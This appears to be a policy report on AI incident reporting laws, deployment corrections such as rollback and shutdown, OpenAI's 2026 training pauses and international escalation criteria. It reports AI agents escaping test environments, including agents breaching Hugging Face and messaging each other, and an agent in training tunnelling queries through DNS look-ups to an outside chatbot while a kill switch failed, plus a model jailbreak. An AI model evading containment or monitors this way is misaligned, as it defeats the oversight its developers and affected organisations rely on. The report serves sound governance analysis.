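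Advance approval suits the sepsis software because the software has one task and doctors can later check whether it was right. It is much less suitable for CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. A plan stating that CodeBot "will learn from user feedback" describes how CodeBot will change but not how it will perform afterwards, and Article 43(4) requires both.

### State laws in the US

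The three state laws concern frontier models, which are those trained with the most computation. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the EU's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | The same, by California's definition | Essentially the same |
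| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |

California's definition covers four kinds of event, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
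3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of New York's law had its own definition, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York then adopted California's definition, so a company covered by both laws can use the same test for each event, though New York gives it less time.

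California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report but do not face that penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while a 3% fine in the EU would be $600 million. The state penalties alone are therefore unlikely to make a large company report something it badly wants to hide.

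Developers do not need approval from any of the three states to update a model. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But California's law does not include a general duty to monitor a product's performance, as Article 72 does. Illinois comes closest to outside checking, since it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

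### The White House's demand

In October 2026, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately report any incident involving their models and to repair the damage without delay. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published explicitly voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

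The task force's demand appears to have no more legal force than the practices. Hoefer names no statute behind it, and Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents. A company that stayed silent would still risk the government's displeasure. The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in September commits them to controls and audits, but it is also a promise rather than a statute.

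Other federal laws are a poor substitute. Fischer and Presta point out that the main law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. This is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to break in.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also override state laws in three areas. If it passed, a company might have fewer sets of rules to follow, but a weak federal definition could replace a stronger state one.

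### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law had been in force for six months. State officials said the breach fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. (GovAI is a research institute that studies AI policy.)

Three of California's four triggers clearly did not apply, because the breach killed or injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The fourth is more debatable, because the agents had left each other messages and reached the internet without permission during a test of hacking ability, not deception. But a regulator would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than merely acted without its knowledge, and that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude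 that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks it was a mistake not to cover such hacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach.

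OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the breach may not fit the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches in the definition, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report this breach, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

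The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

Another difficulty is that the agents were taking part in an internal test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test used several models, including at least one unreleased model. A company could argue that an unreleased model is exempt, and a regulator could reply that the exemption ended when the agents reached someone else's servers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

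The AI Office has acted as though it has authority. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The answers could help settle how far the Act reaches, although the requests themselves are not a ruling on that question.

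Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

A company that falls below a reporting threshold is still subject to other laws. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face breach.

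### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its proposals on 18 September 2026. It argues that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations:

1. **Include near misses in mandatory reporting.** An agent that escapes from a test and damages nothing would then count.
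2. **Include training, evaluation and internal use.** This would remove the doubt about whether the rules cover a model that its developer has not released.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but it could have refused. GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.
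4. **Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.** Hugging Face could detect an intruder without knowing whose it was.
5. **Specify which data developers must preserve.** Independent investigators would depend on these records.
6. **Pilot safe harbours.** These would give a company some legal protection if it reported early and candidly.
7. **Require a plan to fix the failure.** Authorities would check that the developer had carried it out, and other developers would learn from it.

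The case for including near misses in reporting is strong, partly because it would serve the purposes regulators give for their own rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as the first aim of reporting. A system that receives only reports of serious harm can't warn anyone until such harm has occurred. An escape that does no damage may also have the same cause as one that does, and may differ only by luck.

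The first two recommendations would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California, but would not by themselves have made OpenAI notice it any sooner. A duty to report near misses could have helped by requiring the team that saw the first signs in May to pass them on, but only if someone on that team had recognised them as a near miss.

### Objections to wider reporting

A broad duty to report near misses could produce more reports than an authority can read. Suppose a developer's agents run 10 million sessions a day and one session in 100,000 contains a near miss. The developer would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. An authority with 20 investigators, each examining one report a day for 220 working days a year, could read 4,400 of them, or about one in eight. A serious warning might go unread for months among reports of minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong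 file.

A severity threshold would reduce the number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. The FDA lets manufacturers report many routine device malfunctions in quarterly summaries. AI developers could similarly report dangerous near misses within days and group the rest by cause. Whoever groups them could still hide a new problem inside an old category, so the authority would need the right to inspect the underlying records.

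Having several sets of rules also creates extra work. From January 2027, a large developer may have to assess the same event against reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours, five days and 15 days, and report to different authorities, while its engineers are trying to contain the fault. Large developers can handle this more easily than small ones. A shared form, and permission to file an incomplete first report, would remove much of the work without reducing what companies have to disclose.

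Confidentiality is a harder problem because a useful report explains exactly how an agent escaped, which could help an attacker if the weakness remains. The report may also contain customers' conversations or a company's trade secrets. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, and the EU Act has its own confidentiality rules. These rules make it safer to report to an authority, but they conflict with GovAI's aim of sharing lessons across the industry. Authorities could publish the general cause first and withhold the technical details until developers have fixed the weakness.

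The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the companies use this agreement, and a private agreement does not ensure that governments or affected organisations will be informed.

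Legal liability gives companies the strongest reason to write less in their reports. Hoefer observes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing the company. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop a claimant from relying on the facts in it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier proposed safe harbours for this reason.

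US pilots can report safety problems to a long-running system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Unlike a pilot, an AI company can decide how much to spend on preventing failures. If a report cancelled all liability, a careless developer could release a poorly tested agent, report the damage promptly and avoid paying for it.

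A narrower safe harbour could stop a regulator from using the report itself to fine the company, while leaving victims free to sue over the harm and prove it with other evidence. The company would still have some reason to be wary of reporting openly, since a report can help claimants find that evidence. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much the protection would change what AI companies report. To find out, an authority could compare the reports it receives with incidents that auditors or affected organisations discover independently, before and after the protection begins.

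## How a developer limits, reverses or withdraws a system

A developer that finds a fault in a deployed system can respond with anything from blocking one user to deleting the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out this range. By its account, there was very little public work at the time on what to do after a release went wrong. The paper adapts a 2012 NIST guide to computer-security incidents, and later plans from OpenAI and the US government have a similar outline. It is a proposal illustrated with invented cases, so it isn't evidence of how well these responses work.

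### From one blocked user to a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction. The second and third columns apply them to the online shop.

| Correction | What the shop could do | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block the 30 accounts that sent letters with a hidden line | A reliable way to tell users apart |
| Limit how often people use the system | Accept one refund request per account each day | A record of normal use, so the cap spares honest customers |
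| Restrict functions | Filter out any answer that contains an address | A separate switch for each function |
| Restrict uses | Take away the refund tool and leave only questions about orders | Staff who can take over the work |
| Shut down | Take the assistant off the website | A substitute, such as an earlier version or a phone line |

A developer can combine these five options. For example, it might let outside auditors retrain a model for their tests while denying that function to everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback, which is not one of the five, mainly as a fallback that lets customers keep working while the newest model is restricted or off.

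Of the possible responses, shutting a system down does the most harm to people who have done nothing wrong. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up scientific claims, after three days. Few businesses could have come to depend on either in that time. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that thousands of other products rely on.

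### Four stages

The 2023 framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The later stages depend on preparation, because a company has no time during an emergency to renegotiate contracts or find out who is in charge.

The developer first needs to set thresholds at which evidence triggers particular actions. In one example, someone demonstrably uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for approved safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model.

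Someone also needs the authority to act. Software should block some outputs automatically, because a person would respond too late. For other decisions, O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota, which let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model hijacks other customers' requests at night. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down under a written plan.

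To be able to roll back, the developer has to keep an earlier version working, along with its instructions and settings, and test it with customers' current tools. Customers also need to prepare a fallback, which for a hospital might be an older model, ordinary software or its own staff. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict the service, and any promise of minimum uptime needs an exception for emergencies. Otherwise the developer could come under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

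During monitoring and analysis, staff separate real incidents from false alarms and authorised tests, then rank them by likely harm. During execution, they warn the authorities and customers, contain the harm and remove its cause. Suspending an account can contain one person's misuse, but it can't retrieve a pathogen design the person has already shared. Retraining may remove the cause, though it takes time and can introduce new faults. The developer should save the logs and a copy of the faulty version before any repair, or nobody will be able to work out what happened.

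In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, and decides whether to restore the service. It also reviews why its earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, and they accept that some models should never be restored.

### One alarm, from detection to repair

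Suppose 5,000 businesses, including the shop, use a developer's model to handle refunds. The developer releases an update, and at 9:00 the next morning a monitor reports that agents are approving more improper refunds. Based on past alarms, the developer estimates a 30% chance that this one is real. Checking will take four hours.

If the fault is real, it costs the businesses £40,000 an hour. The developer can switch off the refund tool, but the businesses must then process refunds by hand, which costs them £5,000 an hour.

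| | The alarm is false | The alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Wait four hours for the check | £0 | £160,000 |
| Switch off refunds at once | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × £160,000 = £48,000, so switching off refunds is the better choice. In general, let *q* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the hourly harm if it is, and *C* the hourly cost of the restriction. If the restriction stops all the harm, acting at once is cheaper when

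*q* > *C*/*H*

Here *C*/*H* is 12.5%. A complete shutdown that cost £100,000 an hour would not be worth it even if the fault were certain, because it would cost more than the refunds. O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without calculating it, recommending a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for severe responses.

The day might then go like this:

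- **9:00.** The engineer on duty switches off refunds, which the plan lets her do without asking anyone. The developer notifies its customers and saves the logs and the new version.
- **13:00.** Engineers have run the morning's requests through both versions. The update approves 8% of improper requests and the previous version approves 2%, so the alarm was real.
- **15:00.** The previous version passes all the current tests except one. It still obeys instructions hidden in white text, a fault that the update had repaired. The developer adds a filter that strips out hidden text.
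- **17:00.** After an hour's trial on 1% of traffic, every customer is back on the previous version with refunds switched on.
- **Two weeks later.** The developer has found the cause and retrained the model. It tests the result on the saved requests and on new ones, then releases it to a few customers before the rest.

Refunds were off for eight hours, which cost the businesses £40,000. If the developer had waited until 13:00 to act, the businesses would have saved £20,000 in staff time but lost £160,000 in improper refunds. If the alarm had been false, refunds would have resumed at 13:00 and the precaution would have cost £20,000. Businesses that use the same model to book hospital appointments kept their service all day, which they would have lost in a shutdown.

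This calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily and that money can measure it. Some faults do harm too fast for a person to stop them. O'Brien and colleagues recount that in 2012 a fault in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. The table also leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms, which lead staff to start assuming that the next alarm is false too.

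### Old versions and old faults

A rollback restores the whole earlier version, including faults the developer has since fixed, such as the hidden text in the example. Grok's extremist replies in July 2025 began similarly, when an update restored discarded instructions. An older version may also fail with tools that customers have connected since it was last in use.

Rollback works best when a particular release introduced the fault, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed in about a day. It won't help if earlier versions have the same fault. In the case of the hijacked requests, the invented company won't restore any earlier model until it has tested whether that model would do the same thing. Restoring old weights also doesn't remove notes that the faulty version wrote in an agent's memory, so the developer has to check or delete those separately.

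### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has put several parts of this approach in writing. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers its duties under Californian and EU law. It includes a plan for sorting, investigating, containing and reporting incidents, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Employees, users and automated monitors can all raise an alarm. OpenAI may not have taken these ideas from the 2023 paper, since both could have drawn on older practice in computer security.

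In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI accepted the risk of a false alarm by acting without confirmation that Astra had this capability.

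On 18 August, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment and adds that the company moved resources to safety.

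OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. An incident on 20 September caused the pause. An agent in training had to work out who had written an article. When ordinary searches failed, it exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up the address behind a website's name. It encoded questions in its look-ups, and a public chatbot outside the test environment answered them by the same route. The agent first asked for the capital of France to check that the channel worked.

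OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes this to a failed kill switch. *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, The Beijing News, 2026) adds that the emergency plan's automatic stop did not run, and that staff were unsure whether to halt the training before someone ended it by hand. Earlier attempts to use DNS had gone unnoticed because DNS monitoring did not cover that training environment.

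According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluation and any internal use of the newest models with tools, while ChatGPT and the public API (through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models) kept running. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training, even though the old run already penalised such escapes. On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

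These steps cost OpenAI time but took nothing away from the public. The US government's action against Anthropic in June was different.

| Step | What stopped | What existing users lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | One large training run | Nothing |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools | Nothing |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of a new model | Nothing they already had |
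| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June | All customers' access | Products they were using |

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes new controls that OpenAI announced in November. Under these controls, frontier training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has got online. For research jobs, another system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A faster response to orders would have solved only part of the problem in September, because for most of the two and a half hours nobody had given an order. The automatic stop matters more, but it depends on monitors that cover every training environment.

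### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before agents resume |
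| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

The practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) concern agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The three agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

To prepare for incidents, the guidance recommends that developers give agents only the access a task needs, run them on single-use machines, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved destinations. Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in how people have set up the system. They should also score the severity of incidents, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Hoefer explains that after an incident, the guidance recommends tamper-resistant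 logs, an analysis of the root cause, and stronger controls before work resumes.

In OpenAI's September incident, an approved list of destinations might have closed the DNS route. A drill could have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work and that staff didn't know when to use the manual one.

Guidance for other organisations is less advanced. NIST replaced its 2012 incident guide in 2025, and Nelson was still discussing possible changes for AI in May 2026, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, states that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures, but gives no count.

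### A withdrawal ordered by the government

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

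The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, which it did that evening. Customers could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Fortune (2026) reported. If a company can't tell which users a restriction covers, it has to cut off all of them to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

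According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak in which someone asked Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling models for this reason would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which gave it some means of investigating jailbreaks.

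Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the alarm false, and the public can't check that claim because the government had not released the order when Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

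The government first allowed access for selected trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to Fox Business (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds. Customers therefore lost two products for nearly three weeks without learning whether there had been a fault or whether anyone had fixed it. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent and set out in law.

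### Weights that nobody can recall

All these corrections require the developer to control access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights have been published from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. A developer can take down the download page, publish a repaired version and warn people, but existing copies keep working. The developer also loses control if the weights are stolen.

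Cloud companies could close part of this gap. Large models need many specialised chips, most of which are in data centres, so the firms that rent out those chips could help to trace a harmful system and switch it off. They can't do this for a small model running on somebody's laptop.

Once a model's weights are public, another developer may also have to withdraw a model it still controls. In another of the invented cases, people use leaked weights to develop prompts that defeat the filters on a rival developer's more capable model. The rival can't patch the gaps fast enough and has to take the model offline.

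### Why companies wait

A developer bears the cost of a restriction through lost sales, compensation and customers who leave, while much of the harm from waiting falls on other people. Suppose the developer in the refund example must compensate businesses for the whole £20,000 that a four-hour restriction costs them, but for only a tenth of their losses from improper refunds. Waiting would then cost the developer an expected £4,800, a tenth of £48,000. The developer saves money by waiting, even though everyone together would be better off if it acted.

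Competition adds to the pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's slowdown came days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expects that agreement could be hard to reach. Despite commercial pressure, Altman put off OpenAI's stock-market listing that month, citing unfinished safety work, according to 罗.

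O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers pay into a common fund, modelled on the shipping industry's mutual insurance clubs, that would cover part of a member's losses when it had to withdraw a model. This would make it cheaper to act on an alarm that might be false. But the fund wouldn't raise the cost of waiting, so a developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm could still find it cheaper to wait.

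## Deciding which incidents other countries should hear about

A developer can't always contain a fault by correcting its own system. Other governments may need to warn hospitals and banks, or find copies of a model that the developer doesn't control, which they can do only if somebody tells them in time.

Suppose a self-spreading program run by an AI model infects 10 organisations on its first day, and the number doubles daily. Authorities that hear about it on day 4 will face 80 infected organisations, but if they hear only on day 11, after somebody has confirmed serious harm, they will face 10,240. However, if the threshold for telling other countries were so low that 50 countries each sent all the others four alerts a day, every country would receive 196 a day, and its staff might soon stop reading them closely.

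*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cyberattacks. In the SolarWinds campaign, attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone discovered them, and compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. An earlier warning could have protected many of them. NotPetya, a destructive program that did more than $10 billion of damage, spread almost instantly, so no escalation threshold would have left time to respond.

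### Rules from health, finance and aviation

Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries must always notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS. For any other event, officials ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if officials haven't confirmed the cause.

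The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to add up related computer failures. Failures with the same apparent cause count as one major incident if, within six months, they together meet the criteria for one. Firms must check for this every month. One threshold is 100,000 affected clients. If a faulty update stops payments three times in six months, affecting 40,000 clients each time, no single failure passes that threshold, but the total of 120,000 does.

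International aviation rules provide for investigating incidents as well as accidents, and for both compulsory and voluntary reporting. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this essential, because people who fear liability report fewer near misses.

All three systems depend on things that do not exist for AI. Health officials can usually test for a named disease, but there is no comparable test for whether a model has escaped its developer's control. Countries also assess their own ability to respond to outbreaks every year, but no such assessment shows which of them could cope with an escaped model.

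### Eight criteria, applied to one incident

Gomez and colleagues, who worked with the research groups Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, started with 27 possible criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international action and kept eight. An assessor applies them as a series of gates. The outcome is an escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which shares information or offers help; or a discard, which means no international action.

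One of their test cases passes every gate. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access keys. The keys could have let an intruder impersonate agents, including some with permission to use financial accounts. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from the researchers.

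1. Was AI a cause? If not, the assessor discards the incident. If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays in while someone investigates. Moltbook passed with low to medium confidence, because leaving a database open is also an ordinary security mistake.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, but this gate is meant to exclude nothing, so Moltbook passed.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of them leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. None applied to Moltbook.
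4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for related incidents in the past 30 days if they share a component, 60 days if they involve the same kind of use or affected group, and 90 days if different models behave in the same way. The remaining gates then judge the combined harm. The team found no earlier pattern for Moltbook.
5. Has harm occurred, and how severe is it? There are ten categories of harm and five levels of severity. Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category leads to escalation. Moltbook's harm to privacy and finances reached only level 2 or 3.
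6. Does the spread of harm require international coordination? Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if containing it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible. Other harm that is still spreading across borders leads to an alert. The team answered no for Moltbook.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences elsewhere, even though it has stopped spreading? Again, the team answered no.
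8. Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, from a weakness that other developers or countries may share? Moltbook met both conditions, so the outcome was an alert. Otherwise the team would have discarded it.

The alert is based on incomplete evidence, because only Moltbook's access logs could show whether anyone got in before Wiz did. If an intruder had used the keys to make payments, the team would have escalated the incident at gate 5.

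Gate 6 also has a serious flaw, because it escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however slight the harm. If the online shop's assistant wrongly refused one refund in Britain and another in Ireland, the rule would trigger an international response. Moltbook arguably met this condition too, since its 35,000 email addresses probably belonged to people in several countries. A minimum severity at this gate would prevent many needless escalations.

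### The test on ten incidents

The team applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to variations on them. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | 5, severity |
| Grok produces sexualised images of real people | Escalate | 6, spread |
| Moltbook exposes its database | Alert | 8, near miss |
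| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | 6, spread |
| An agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard | 1, cause |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | 2, scope |
| OpenAI allegedly doesn't warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | 1, cause |
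| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign that uses AI | Escalate | 5, severity |
| The same campaign plants false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5, severity |

The variations show that a single fact can change whether an incident escalates. If an AI system had clearly helped to produce the ricin, the incident would have escalated at gate 3.

This is evidence that people can apply the criteria to very different incidents, but not that the criteria give the right answers. The same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them, with no independent judgement of which ones deserved escalation. The last two incidents overlap, so there were fewer than ten separate tests. The team also chose some incidents because they were difficult, so the results don't show what share of ordinary incidents would qualify for escalation.

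Some of the results are inconsistent. The framework excludes no domains, yet the team discarded the military case as out of scope while rating it potentially the most severe of the ten. They wrote in one passage that gate 5 caught the Grok case, but in the detailed results they scored it at level 3 and escalated it at gate 6. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different decisions, and officials in different countries would probably disagree more than the members of one team. The team recommends exercises with policymakers and developers. The most useful exercise would be to give officials from several countries only the information available on the first day of an incident, then compare their decisions. No government is known to have used the criteria in a live incident.

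The criteria also have a gap when the developer is in one country and the affected organisation is in another, as when OpenAI's agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. If US officials had applied the criteria after the breach ended, they would have found limited harm in a single country and no continuing spread. The result would probably have been an alert at most, although the Australian government plainly needed to know. The nuclear rules handle this better by requiring a country to report any accident whose radiation could cross a border, however minor the accident is at home. An equivalent rule for AI would require notifying any country where a foreign developer's system had broken into someone's computers.

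### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults in existing reporting rules. One is that most require confirmed harm, which the developer may be unable to see. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice the copying within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the model. A hospital that the thieves later attack sees the damage but may not know which model they used. Escalating before harm is confirmed is most justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the cause and the effect, which are the cases Gate 3 is meant for.

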